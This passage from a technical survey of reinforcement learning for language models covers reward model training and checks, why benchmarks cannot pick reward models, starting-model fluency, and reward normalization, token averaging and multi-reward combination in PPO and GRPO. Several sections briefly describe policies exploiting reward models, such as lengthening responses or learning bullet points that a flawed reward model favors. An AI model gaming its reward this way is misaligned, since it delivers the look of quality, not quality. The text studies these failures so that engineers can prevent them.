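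The end token also determines where the software reads the score. A reward model outputs a number at every token, but its training loss uses only the number at the end token. The other numbers are meaningless, so software that reads the score one position too early trains the policy on noise. In one summary that the team printed, the numbers shown before the end token range from −7.04 to 0.24, and the valid score is 0.65.

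A summary without an end token has no valid score. Huang and colleagues sampled 53 tokens for each summary, the length of the longest human-written one, and cut the text at the first end token. If a sample had no end token, they assigned it a fixed score of −1, which also discouraged long summaries.

Giving unfinished summaries a score of −1 penalizes them only if finished summaries usually score higher. The reward model's zero point is arbitrary, so without an adjustment it might score ordinary summaries around −5, and the policy would gain by never stopping. To prevent this, the team shifted all scores so that the human-written summaries averaged 0. This makes the problem less likely but doesn't rule it out. In one of their examples, a finished summary from the fine-tuned 1B model scores −3.4, well below the −1 for an unfinished one. Setting the penalty relative to the other scores avoids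 the problem. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), NVIDIA's report on a family of reasoning models, penalizes responses that mix languages this way, giving each one the lowest score in the batch minus 10.

### Probabilities that the software can reproduce

Before the first update on a batch, every importance ratio in PPO should be 1. Dropout prevents this because it switches off random parts of the network during training to reduce overfitting, so two passes over the same text give different probabilities. Clipping then acts on differences caused by dropout rather than by policy updates, and the estimate of the KL penalty becomes unreliable. Huang and colleagues switched dropout off in all three stages.

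Sampling temperature can cause a similar error. To sample at a temperature of 0.7, the software divides the network's raw outputs by 0.7, which makes likely tokens likelier. It has to do the same division when it computes probabilities for training. In an informal test, Hugging Face left out the second division, and the KL divergence rose faster than expected while performance got worse. A mismatch in padding was harmless. Generation needs padding on the left of the prompt and reward training put it on the right of the text, but this changed the 6.9B reward model's average score by only about 0.0005.

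Ratios that stay at exactly 1 after several updates are also a bad sign, because they mean the policy isn't changing. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (Haque, Islam and Karray, 2026) traced such a failure to LoRA, a method that freezes a model's weights and trains small added matrices instead. Some software combinations silently marked the added matrices as frozen too. The run generated rollouts and computed losses as usual, but the reward gain was zero. Merging the fine-tuned matrices into the model and attaching new ones fixed the problem.

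PPO's value function also needs a starting point. OpenAI's 2019 code set the weights of the value function's output layer to zero, so at first it predicted a reward of zero everywhere. Huang and colleagues instead started the value function from the reward model, citing earlier work in which this improved the first updates and reduced drift. This helps only partly, because the reward model's outputs before the end token are meaningless, as described above, and the value function has to learn its predictions there during the run.

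The evidence for most of these details is that the mechanism is plausible and the pipeline works. Huang and colleagues compared runs with and without reward whitening, a rescaling of the rewards that the next section covers, but did not measure how much each of the other details contributes.

### Training and checking a reward model

To make a reward model, Huang and colleagues took the fine-tuned model, replaced its output layer with one that returns a single number, and trained it for one pass over the comparisons with the loss given earlier. OpenAI had also used a single pass in 2019 to avoid overfitting, since one of its tasks had only about 5,000 labels. Wang and colleagues tried longer training on their 82,000 pairs and found that one pass worked best.

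Some of those 82,000 pairs were artificial. If the worse response always comes from a weaker model, the pairs are too easy. So the NVIDIA team gave the stronger of two models a slightly off-topic version of the prompt and used its answer as the bad response. The good response came from the weaker model. The reward model then had to detect that a fluent response didn't answer the question asked. Asking strong models for subtly wrong answers didn't work.

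The basic check is accuracy on comparisons held out from training, which is how often the reward model gives the higher score to the response people preferred. Huang and colleagues measured 0.628 for the 1B reward model, 0.669 for the 2.8B and 0.689 for the 6.9B, where guessing would give 0.5. The test was harder than the training data, since it included 241 different pairings of summary sources and the training set only 47. Accuracy also varied widely between batches of test comparisons, from 0.508 to 0.771 for the 1B model. On news articles, which none of the reward models had seen in training, accuracy was almost the same as on Reddit posts.

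Accuracy also depends on how clear the choice was to the annotators, who gave a confidence value from 1 to 9. The 6.9B model scored 0.765 on pairs marked 9, about 0.58 on those marked 4 or 6, and 0.795 on those marked 1. Huang and colleagues were puzzled by the high accuracy at "very low" confidence. The scale probably runs from a strong preference for one summary to a strong preference for the other, with 5 as a tie, because no pairs in the results have the value 5 and accuracy falls steadily from both ends towards the middle. If so, the reward models did well where people had clear preferences, and the low average partly reflects pairs that people found hard to judge.

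Calibration is a stricter check because it tests the size of the score differences as well as which response scores higher. An engineer groups pairs by score difference and compares the accuracy in each group with the probability that the Bradley-Terry model predicts. In the reproduction, accuracy rose with the score difference but did not match the predicted curve. Calibration matters for training because the policy is optimized against the scores themselves. A reward model that doubles every score difference has the same effect as halving $\beta$.

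The team also used GPT-3.5 to judge the same pairs, to check whether the reward models had learned only quirks of the dataset. The 2.8B and 6.9B reward models agreed with it 72.6 and 76.7 percent of the time. The 1B model agreed only about 40 percent of the time, less than chance, although it agreed with people more often than not. This check would have flagged the 1B model before PPO began. But GPT-3.5 also judged the finished policies, so a reward model that shared its biases, such as a preference for longer summaries, would have scored well in both tests.

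A policy trained with DPO also implies a score for every response. Given the same training comparisons in the same order, these implied scores were less accurate than the explicit reward model's at all three sizes.

### Why a benchmark cannot choose the reward model

Engineers usually compare reward models on a benchmark such as RewardBench, which measures accuracy on a public set of response pairs. Wang and colleagues used it to compare starting points for their reward model. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the score rose from 92.0 with 7 billion parameters to 95.2 with 72 billion. At 14 billion parameters, the newer reasoning model Qwen3 scored lower than Qwen2.5 even with its reasoning mode off (91.7 against 93.2), perhaps because Qwen3's training had focused on mathematics and code.

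The NVIDIA team found that reward models with low RewardBench scores typically produced poor policies, but the highest-scoring reward model did not necessarily produce the best policy. They suspect that differences between scores above 90 are not very informative, and that resistance to exploitation matters more. When they trained a 7B policy against reward models of different sizes, the smallest reward model improved the policy's score on ArenaHard, a test of answers to difficult user requests, largely because responses became longer. Much of that gain disappeared once the scoring corrected for style. With the 72B reward model, response lengths stayed stable and the style-corrected score was the best. That model also had the highest RewardBench score of the group, so this experiment doesn't contradict the RewardBench ranking.

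A clearer counterexample comes from generative reward models, which write out a comparison of two responses before choosing one. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained the same 8B policy separately with two of them, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B. The two reward models' accuracies differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks, and the measured reward rose steadily in both runs. However, the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed, while the one trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following.

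Lai and colleagues attribute the difference to correct choices made for the wrong reasons. In their example, a user describes freezing during a presentation, and the reward model correctly chooses the sympathetic reply, but because it has bullet points. A policy trained on such judgements learns to write bullet points. On the three benchmarks, 37 to 62 percent of RRM-32B's correct choices had unsound reasons, compared with 20 to 40 percent for Qwen3-14B. The explanation is plausible, but the measurement depends heavily on Gemini 3 Pro, which both wrote the reference reasons and judged whether the evaluated models' reasons matched them.

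The match between the reward model and the policy also matters. *RewardBench 2* (2025) tested reward models built on a different model from the policy or trained on a different kind of prompt. They did well on the benchmark and in best-of-N selection, which samples several responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, but they lagged when used for PPO. Six well-matched reward models scored between 59.9 and 68.7 on the benchmark, yet the policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.4. Wang and colleagues also found that prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data often made their runs unstable or caused them to collapse, so they drew the prompts for this stage from that data.

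Ranking accuracy also counts every error equally, although some errors don't hurt the policy and some even help it. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proposes versions of accuracy that weight errors by how much they harm policy gradient training. These versions usually predicted the trained policy's performance better, but the correlation was sometimes still weak. For now, a benchmark can rule out poor reward models, but choosing among the good ones requires short trial training runs, evaluated by a judge other than the reward model.

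### How good the starting model must be

When the reward is learned, the policy must already write text that the reward model can score sensibly. Haque and colleagues tried to find how fluent the policy must be at the start. They fine-tuned five small models, with 70 to 410 million parameters, on three kinds of text and then ran 250 steps of PPO on each. They measured fluency by perplexity on held-out text. A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. The table shows the perplexity after fine-tuning, with the change in reward from PPO in brackets.

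| Model | TinyStories (children's stories) | CNN/DailyMail (news) | Wikitext-103 (encyclopedia) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-70M | 51.4 (−0.08) | 70.3 (−0.19) | 115.1 (−0.06) |
| Pythia-160M | 13.5 (+0.24) | 29.4 (−0.20) | 53.5 (+0.04) |
| Pythia-410M | 6.5 (+1.36) | 16.2 (−0.26) | 25.4 (−1.04) |
| SmolLM2-135M | 7.0 (+0.23) | 18.8 (−0.19) | 24.4 (+0.02) |
| SmolLM2-360M | 5.3 (+0.72) | 12.7 (0.00) | 16.7 (+0.27) |

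Haque and colleagues propose that PPO is worth running only if perplexity is below about 20. All three statistically significant gains (Pythia-410M on children's stories, and SmolLM2-360M on both children's stories and encyclopedia text) were below 20, and the only significant loss was above it. But low perplexity wasn't enough, since three of the news runs were also below 20 and none of them improved. Four of the five gains above 0.2 came from the children's stories, so the threshold may partly reflect which text was easy.

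The design has other limits, several of which the team acknowledges. The researchers made synthetic preference pairs by cutting a text short, shuffling it or swapping it with another to produce the worse version. Each reward model started from the fine-tuned model it would later score, so a weak starting model also meant a weak reward model, and the experiment can't separate their effects. The team measured gains in the reward that PPO was optimizing, without human judgement. Perplexity depends on how a model splits text into tokens, so a threshold of 20 doesn't transfer directly to other models.

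An automatic checker scores strange text as reliably as fluent text, but the policy has to produce a correct answer occasionally, because a group of rollouts that are all wrong gives no gradient. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tested this with two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end and adding 3 to the first digit. Three small models learned to do each operation almost perfectly on its own, but none solved any of 150 held-out problems that combined the two, even with 64 attempts at each. After 150 GRPO updates, two of the models still solved none. The third, Gemma-3-1B, averaged 48 percent over three seeds. It had solved 6 of 2,000 training prompts before the run, which was apparently enough for learning to start.

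Fine-tuning on just 100 examples of combined problems made a large difference. Qwen3-1.7B then solved 6 percent of the test problems, and GRPO raised this to 45 percent. These are toy tasks, but they show why an engineer should measure success on the training prompts, with many samples for each. If the reward is always zero, the cause may also be a bug. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about training with automatic checks on one or a few GPUs, Verma (2026) recommends first checking whether rewards vary within a group, whether the code extracts answers correctly, and how it scores their format.

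Reinforcement learning can improve even a surprisingly weak starting model. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a 1B model from scratch on 50 billion tokens and applied GRPO to copies saved along the way. With the copy saved after only 4 billion tokens, GRPO raised accuracy on grade-school mathematics from about 2 to 18 percent. That figure comes from successful runs; with copies saved between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some seeds didn't improve. On harder, competition-style problems, adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to pretraining substantially increased the gain from reinforcement learning. A model four times as large started with higher accuracy but gained no more.

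More supervised fine-tuning does not always prepare a model better for reinforcement learning. In the experiments of Bansal and colleagues, it lowered scores on six non-mathematical benchmarks by 4 to 8 points on average, and reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models of up to 12 billion parameters on mathematics with automatic checks. In one set of runs with Llama3-8B, the score after fine-tuning explained only 43 percent of the variation in the score after reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning for more epochs on the same examples kept raising the score at that stage, but the score after reinforcement learning stopped improving or fell. Fine-tuning on the shortest examples brought quick progress at first but led to a lower final score than using randomly chosen examples.

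Two other measurements predicted the final result better. One is the loss on held-out examples, which rises when fine-tuning starts to overfit, even while benchmark scores are still improving. The other is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in many attempts, since reinforcement learning can make those occasional successes more frequent. Kang and colleagues suggest discarding, before reinforcement learning begins, any fine-tuned model that has both a lower score and a higher held-out loss than another candidate.

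## Scaling rewards and weighting tokens

A rollout ends with a single score, but the optimizer needs a weight for every token. On the first update from a fresh batch, when all importance ratios are 1, the policy moves in the direction

$$g = \sum_i \sum_t c_i\,A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x_i, y_{i,<t}), \qquad A_i = \frac{f(r_i)-b_i}{s_i}$$

Here $r_i$ is the raw score of response $i$, and $f$ is any reshaping of it, such as a cap on extreme values. Subtracting the baseline $b_i$ and dividing by the scale $s_i$ gives the advantage. The factor $c_i$ depends on how the software averages the loss over tokens and responses. (With PPO's value function each token has its own advantage, but the engineer faces the same choices.)

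Multiplying every weight by the same constant changes little. Adam, the usual optimizer, divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so a constant factor mostly cancels. The differences in weight between prompts, between responses, and between early and late training do matter. The cancellation is incomplete because Adam adds a small constant to the divisor, which shortens the steps when gradients are tiny. TensorFlow and PyTorch apply this added constant at different points in the formula, so in Hugging Face's reproduction of OpenAI's 2019 code, the same setting of 0.00001 gave larger early steps in PyTorch. After two epochs, PPO was clipping 2.0 percent of the ratios instead of 0.5 percent, and the policy had moved about six times as far, measured by KL divergence.

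### A common scale for learned rewards

A reward model's scores have an arbitrary zero point, and their spread varies from one reward model to another. To standardize both, OpenAI's 2019 code sampled responses from the reference model, measured the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of their scores, and replaced each score $r$ with $(r-\mu)/\sigma$. It did this before training the reward model and again afterwards.

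Huang and colleagues shifted their reward scores but did not rescale them. On the validation comparisons, the scores had a standard deviation of 1.36 for the 2.8B reward model and 1.91 for the 6.9B one. Both PPO runs used $\beta = 0.05$. Because scaling up the scores is equivalent to lowering $\beta$, the KL penalty was about 30 percent weaker for the larger policy, relative to the spread of its reward scores.

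### Whitening rewards and advantages

PPO code often standardizes again during the run, on each minibatch. Whitening subtracts the mean $m$ of a set of numbers and divides by their standard deviation $s$. For rewards, OpenAI's code then added the mean back:

$$\text{advantages: } \frac{x-m}{s} \qquad\qquad \text{rewards: } \frac{x-m}{s}+m$$

In Hugging Face's example, nine rewards run from 1.2 to 2.0, with a mean of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 0.26. Reward whitening stretches them to between 0.05 and 3.15, still centred on 1.6. Full whitening would give −1.55 to 1.55. Engineers call the reward version whitening without shifting the mean, and the code selects it with `shift_mean=False`. (Hugging Face's explanation of the flag has this the wrong way round, but its code is right.)

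The mean matters because PPO whitens the rewards of individual tokens, most of which are just small KL penalties. Subtracting the mean would add a fixed bonus or penalty per token, and so favor longer or shorter responses. Adding the mean back doesn't quite prevent this. The whitened reward equals $x/s + m(1-1/s)$, where $x$ is the token's original reward and $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation, and the second term is the same for every token. Take a summary of 30 tokens with a reward of 3 at the last token and 0 elsewhere, so that $m = 0.1$ and $s = 0.54$. After whitening, the last token has a reward of 5.5 and each of the others −0.086. Twenty extra tokens would then lower the total reward by 1.7, provided that the code leaves padding out of the calculation.

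Huang and colleagues trained summarizers against a learned reward, with and without reward whitening. With whitening, the summaries were shorter, and GPT-3.5 preferred them less often. At equal lengths, the two versions did about equally well, so whitening seems to have changed length more than quality. The constant term might be part of the reason, though the ablation did not test causes. The rescaling should matter less, since it multiplies the score and the KL penalty alike, and advantage whitening later removes the overall scale. But it does change what the value function has to predict, and their value function began as a copy of the unscaled reward model.

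Advantage whitening is more widely useful. Lambert explains in *Lecture 4* that it keeps gradients at a similar size from batch to batch. Without it, uniformly high or low rewards could produce an outsized update. The code must exclude padding here too. If half the positions are padding with an advantage of zero, the measured standard deviation falls by a factor of about 1.4, and the real advantages become too large by the same factor.

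### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

GRPO standardizes rewards within each group instead. With an automatic check that returns 1 or 0 and eight rollouts per prompt, the advantages depend only on how many rollouts were correct. The last two columns give the size of the resulting update with and without dividing by the standard deviation.

| Correct of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Update size, divided | Update size, undivided |
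| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

(PyTorch's default standard deviation divides by $G-1$ instead of $G$, which turns +2.65 and −0.38 into +2.47 and −0.35. The factor is the same for every group of eight, so it does no harm.)

The update sizes come from an identity that Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove for right-or-wrong rewards. Let $k$ of $G$ rollouts be correct, so that the standard deviation is $s = \sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. Each correct rollout has the advantage $(1-k/G)/s$ and each wrong one $-(k/G)/s$. Write $\bar g_+$ and $\bar g_-$ for the average gradient of the log-probability over the correct and the wrong rollouts. Averaging over the group gives

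$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_i A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x) = \frac{k(G-k)}{G^2\,s}\,(\bar g_+ - \bar g_-) = s\,(\bar g_+ - \bar g_-)$$

Without the division, the factor is $s^2$. In both cases, the update is largest when half the rollouts are correct. Dividing by $s$ makes the update shrink more slowly as a prompt becomes very hard or very easy.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls the extra weight on very hard and very easy prompts a difficulty bias. Its variant, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the group's standard deviation. It also changes the averaging over tokens, as described below. With large groups, training without the division maximizes the average success rate $p$, while GRPO maximizes the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. GRPO therefore weights a small gain in $p$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$,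 which is 2 for a prompt that the policy solves half the time and 4.6 for one it solves 5 or 95 percent of the time.

Bay and Yearick estimated the practical effect using Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with Llama-3.1-8B's success rate on each. In the limit of large groups, problems with a success rate below 10 or above 90 percent account for 13.9 percent of the total gradient without the division and 24.7 percent with it. In a simulation with groups of eight, the shares were 14.3 and 17.0 percent.

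Over 150 steps of the simulation, the average success rate on the hardest quarter of the problems reached 0.99 with GRPO and 0.88 with Dr. GRPO. But the simulated policy had a separate adjustable number for each problem, so learning on one problem could not affect another. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which is never above 0.5, and this at least doubles the size of every step. If both versions used the same learning rate, part of GRPO's lead came from its larger steps.

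For right-or-wrong rewards, dividing by the group's standard deviation can't change much. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), on training recommender systems, shows that the division changes the relative weight of any two groups containing both right and wrong answers by a factor of at most $G/(2\sqrt{G-1})$, where $G$ is the group size. This limit is about 1.5 for groups of 8 and about 4 for groups of 64.

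### Graded scores and noise

Scores from a reward model have no such limit. Suppose four responses to one prompt score 2.01, 2.00, 1.99 and 2.00, differences that are probably noise, and four responses to another prompt score 4, 2, 0 and 2. The standard deviations are 0.007 and 1.41. Dividing by them gives both groups the same advantages: +1.41, 0, −1.41 and 0. The small constant that software adds to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero, 0.0001 in Lambert's code, is much too small to prevent this.

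If these two groups make up the batch, its standard deviation is 1.00. Subtracting each group's mean and dividing by this number gives advantages of ±0.01 in the first group and ±2 in the second, so the near-tie has almost no effect. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* shows that, in general, dividing by the batch's standard deviation makes a group's share of the squared advantages proportional to its share of the variance in rewards. Dividing by each group's own standard deviation instead gives every group that isn't tied the same share.

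*RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for agents, gives a lower limit on the resulting noise, measured as the gradient's mean squared error. The limit is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards, so all else being equal, it is a hundred times higher for a group whose rewards have a tenth of the standard deviation.

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) tested this on open-ended tasks graded by a language model. A 7B policy improved faster and reached a higher peak reward when the training code subtracted the group mean but did not divide. This result agrees with the arithmetic, but it comes from a side experiment that used a different grader from the main runs and measured success by the reward the policy was optimizing.

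### Limiting extreme scores

Reward models can also give one response a wildly wrong score. If the last score in the group 4, 2, 0 and 2 were 20 by mistake, GRPO's advantages would be −0.32, −0.57, −0.82 and +1.70. The best of the correctly scored responses would have an advantage of +1.41 without the error, but its advantage is now negative, so the update makes it less likely. As the faulty score grows, the other three advantages all approach −0.58 and the differences between them vanish. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) analyzes this case and finds that using a more robust centre, such as a median, does not fix the problem while the divisor still includes the outlier. The error is hard to spot in a plot of advantages, because no advantage in a group of four can exceed 1.73.

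The simplest protection is to clip the raw score, $f(r) = \min(\max(r,-c),\,c)$, before computing anything else. With $c = 5$ the advantages become +0.65, −0.39, −1.43 and +1.17, so the genuine 4 has a positive advantage again. However, clipping makes all scores above the limit equal. A limit that was safe at the start of a run can therefore stop learning later, because once the policy scores above 5 on every rollout, the group is tied and the reward provides no gradient.

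A sigmoid does the same job gradually:

$$f(r) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(r-m)}}$$

Here $m$ is a threshold and $\alpha$ sets how sharp the transition is. With $\alpha = 1$, raising a response's score from the threshold to 2 points above it increases the reward by 0.38, while raising it from 4 to 6 points above the threshold adds only 0.016. Pushing scores into the extreme range, where reward models are least reliable, therefore adds little reward.

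*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for such a shape, with a threshold estimated separately for each prompt. If the shaped reward must stay between 0 and $B$, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probabilities by factors between 1 and $e^{B/\beta}$. Average response quality rises if every response better than the current average gets the largest factor and every worse one gets the smallest, so the best bounded reward is a hard threshold. The sigmoid approaches this threshold as $\alpha$ grows, and the paper proves that some value of $\alpha$ does at least as well as using the user's true utility as the reward.

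The proof takes that utility as known, so it doesn't cover errors in the reward model, but the bound still limits their effect. With rewards between 0 and 1, a score can be at most 1 too high, which at $\beta = 0.1$ would multiply a response's probability by the factor of 22,000 calculated earlier. If an unbounded score were 3 points too high, the factor would be about ten trillion.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation undoes much of the sigmoid's compression. For example, if four responses score 4, 5, 6 and 5 points above the threshold, the sigmoid compresses their rewards to between 0.982 and 0.998, which should mean that all four are good enough. GRPO's division spreads them out again, giving advantages of −1.65, +0.31, +1.04 and +0.31. A bounded reward therefore needs a scale that does not shrink when the group's rewards are close together.

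### Tests of normalization on one codebase

*Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared normalization methods on the same software and models. The team trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on sets of 5,000 easy, medium or hard math problems with automatically checked answers. Each step used 128 prompts with 8 rollouts each and no KL penalty. The team tracked average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. They trained both base models and "aligned" ones, which had already been through post-training. The aligned models had little room to improve, gaining about 2 percent in accuracy.

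On easy problems, training was more stable and more effective without dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. The policy soon solved almost every problem, so the standard deviation fell and dividing by it inflated the gradients. On hard problems, the rewards stayed varied and the division made little difference. The team then centred advantages on the group mean and compared dividing by the standard deviation of the group with dividing by that of the whole batch. The batch standard deviation worked clearly better for both sizes of base model, and the team recommends using it with the group mean.

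They attribute the benefit to smaller gradients, but this explanation holds only while the batch's standard deviation is larger than the group's. In a group of eight with both right and wrong answers, the standard deviation is at least 0.33, so dividing by it multiplies the advantages by at most about 3. But when 99 percent of all rollouts are correct, the batch's standard deviation is only 0.10, and the only wrong answer in a group of eight has an advantage of −8.8 instead of −2.65. The recommended pairing is therefore risky on very easy data, where the team saw instability. Leaving out the groups that are all right or all wrong when computing the batch's standard deviation keeps it at or above 0.33.

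The study also reports that normalizing both mean and standard deviation over the batch worked better with rewards on a larger scale. For a right-or-wrong reward the formula cancels any change of scale, so this difference must have another cause, possibly chance. The published configuration lists one random seed. (The section on training recipes covers ScaleRL, a larger study that also compared normalizations.)

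### Averaging over tokens

The remaining factor, $c_i$, determines how much each token of a long response counts. Let a batch have $N$ responses to $P$ prompts, and let response $i$ have $T_i$ tokens. The common rules are:

- per response, $c_i = 1/(N\,T_i)$: average over each response's tokens, then over responses, as in GRPO;
- per token, $c_i = 1/(T_1+\dots+T_N)$: average over all tokens in the batch;
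- per prompt, $c_i = 1/(P\,M_i)$, where $M_i$ is the number of tokens in all responses to the same prompt: average over the tokens in each group, then over prompts;
- by a constant, $c_i = 1/(N\,L)$, where $L$ is a fixed length such as the maximum allowed, as in Dr. GRPO.

If a batch contains two responses to the same prompt, one of 100 tokens and one of 1,000, per-response averaging gives each token a weight of 0.005 in the short response and 0.0005 in the long one. Per-token and per-prompt averaging both give every token a weight of about 0.0009. If the responses answer different prompts, per-prompt averaging gives the same weights as per-response averaging. Per-prompt averaging thus keeps prompts with long answers from dominating the batch, but weights all tokens equally within a prompt. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, is usually cited as the example of per-token averaging, although its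 published formula averages within one prompt's group.

The policy gradient derived earlier gives all tokens of all responses the same weight. Dividing by $T_i$ is therefore equivalent to replacing the advantage $A_i$ with $A_i/T_i$. A wrong answer of 1,000 tokens is then penalized a tenth as much as one of 100 tokens, which favors longer wrong answers over shorter ones. Among correct answers, short ones are rewarded the most.

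Liu, Chen and colleagues observed this when they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics with a right-or-wrong reward. With GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after the reward had almost stopped improving. With Dr. GRPO, length levelled off, incorrect responses to the test problems were substantially shorter, and accuracy was about the same. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model showed the same pattern. Dr. GRPO changes both the averaging and the division, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects, but only the averaging depends directly on length.

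In a separate experiment, *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that repeated fine-tuning on both correct and incorrect responses produced longer outputs than repeated fine-tuning on correct responses alone. These results suggest another reason why R1-Zero's responses grew steadily during training. GRPO's averaging would have lengthened wrong answers even if the model had not been learning to reason at greater length, though such learning, which many people saw as the explanation, may account for some of the growth.

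The problem is older than GRPO. Liu, Chen and colleagues checked five open-source implementations of PPO for language models and found that all of them divided the loss by response length, although PPO's formula does not. They suspect this habit came from pretraining, where every text fills the same fixed length and the division is harmless.

Token weights can also become unequal by accident. To save memory, training software often processes a batch in small pieces and adds up their gradients. If the 100-token response and the 1,000-token response are in different pieces, and the code averages over the tokens of each piece separately, each token's weight is again 0.005 in the short response and 0.0005 in the long one. To keep the weights equal, the code has to divide by the token count of the whole batch.

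Lambert warns that per-token averaging may favor long-winded answers, because long responses contribute more of the gradient. Long responses do dominate the update and its noise, but this is expected in an unbiased estimate of the policy gradient. *λ-GRPO* (2025) learns the weighting of tokens during training instead of using a fixed rule.

The effect of this choice on accuracy is less clear. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on correct responses with training on incorrect ones, then repeated the comparison with Dr. GRPO's correction and found the same performance trends. In *Tricks or Traps?*, the 8B base model converged faster and reached higher peak accuracy with per-token averaging, especially on hard problems, but the aligned 8B model did better with per-response averaging on most datasets. The paper suggests that equal token weights are unnecessary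 or even harmful once a model reasons well, but it does not test that explanation.

### Responses that hit the length limit

A response that reaches the maximum length before giving its answer scores 0, even if its reasoning was sound. Overlong filtering gives every token in such a response zero weight, so it neither rewards nor penalizes the response. In tests by Liu, Liu and colleagues, filtering helped considerably with a limit of 8,000 tokens and much less with 20,000. At the higher limit, more of the truncated responses were repeating themselves and would never have finished, so they were real failures.

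Huang and colleagues instead gave unfinished summaries a fixed penalty, which makes sense when any good answer fits within the limit. With the aligned Qwen3 model, filtering reduced the share of truncated responses that repeated themselves without ending, even though it removes the penalty for rambling. The checker can also err in the other direction. Some responses gave the right answer, rambled on until the limit, and still scored 1.

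The team's method, Lite PPO, combines its two main recommendations (group mean with batch standard deviation, and per-token averaging) with PPO's clipped loss and no value function. On the 4B base model, Lite PPO improved steadily while GRPO and DAPO collapsed after an early peak. It also did better on the 8B base model with hard problems. DAPO includes several further techniques, and the result suggests that some are unnecessary for these models. All the runs used one model family, and the team cautions that other families may behave differently.

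### Matching the choice to the reward

When a check marks each response right or wrong and groups have about eight responses, whether to divide rewards by the group's standard deviation is a minor decision. Training without the division targets the average success rate, while training with it puts somewhat more effort into the hardest prompts. How the loss is averaged over tokens matters more, at least for response length. Equal token weights are the better default when training starts from a base model. For a model that has already been post-trained, the limited evidence favors per-response averaging.

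Graded scores from a reward model or a judge should have the group mean subtracted but should not be divided by the group's standard deviation. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation, or by one measured once on the reference model's responses, keeps the differences between nearly tied responses small. Any clipping or sigmoid should be applied before the baseline is computed. For PPO with a learned reward, whitening advantages is a sensible default, but the ablation gives no reason to whiten rewards as well. None of these choices corrects a reward model that prefers long answers, so the policy will still learn to write them under equal token weights.

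Adding a second reward can reverse the advice about dividing by the standard deviation. *GDPO* (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 models to call software tools, with one reward for correctness and another for format. With GRPO, the models produced the correct format 76 percent of the time, but they never did when GRPO omitted the division.

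## Combining several rewards and finding their side effects

The tool-calling models in *GDPO* were trained with two automatic rewards. The correctness reward compared the tool calls with known correct ones and ranged from −3 to 3, while the format reward was 0 or 1. Subtracting the group's mean from the total doesn't change these scales, so a difference in correctness could count up to six times as much as a difference in format. Dividing by the group's standard deviation helps when every rollout in a group has the same correctness score, because only format then varies and the division scales that variation up to a standard deviation of 1. *SAW* (2026) found on the same task that the correctness reward levelled off quickly while the format reward was still changing, so such groups probably became common. That would explain why the models learned format only with the division.

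Developers want an assistant to be correct, helpful, safe and reasonably brief, and they usually measure each quality with its own signal. They can add these signals together, make one depend on another, treat some as limits, or train on them one after another.

### Weighted sums

The simplest way to combine rewards is a weighted sum, $w_1 r_1 + \dots + w_K r_K$, where $w_k$ is the weight of reward $r_k$. A reward's influence on the update depends on its weight multiplied by its standard deviation within the group of answers to the same prompt. If a helpfulness reward model and an automatic safety check score four answers to one prompt, and both have a weight of 1, the one whose scores vary more has more influence.

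| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Sum | Advantage, normalized after summing | Advantage, normalized before summing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4 | 0 | 4 | +1.17 | −0.39 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 | +0.65 | +1.02 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.39 | +0.13 |
| D | −2 | 1 | −1 | −1.43 | −0.76 |

With GRPO's usual calculation, the unsafe answer A gets the largest advantage, because helpfulness has a standard deviation of 2.24 and safety only 0.43. Doubling the weight on safety only makes A tie with B. Safety would need a weight of 5.2 to vary as much as helpfulness does. No fixed weight stays right for long, because the standard deviation of the safety score depends on how many answers are unsafe. If only one in 100 is unsafe, it drops to 0.10.

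The last column shows the remedy in *GDPO*, which normalizes each reward within the group before adding:

$$A_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i} - \mathrm{mean}(r_k)}{\mathrm{std}(r_k)}$$

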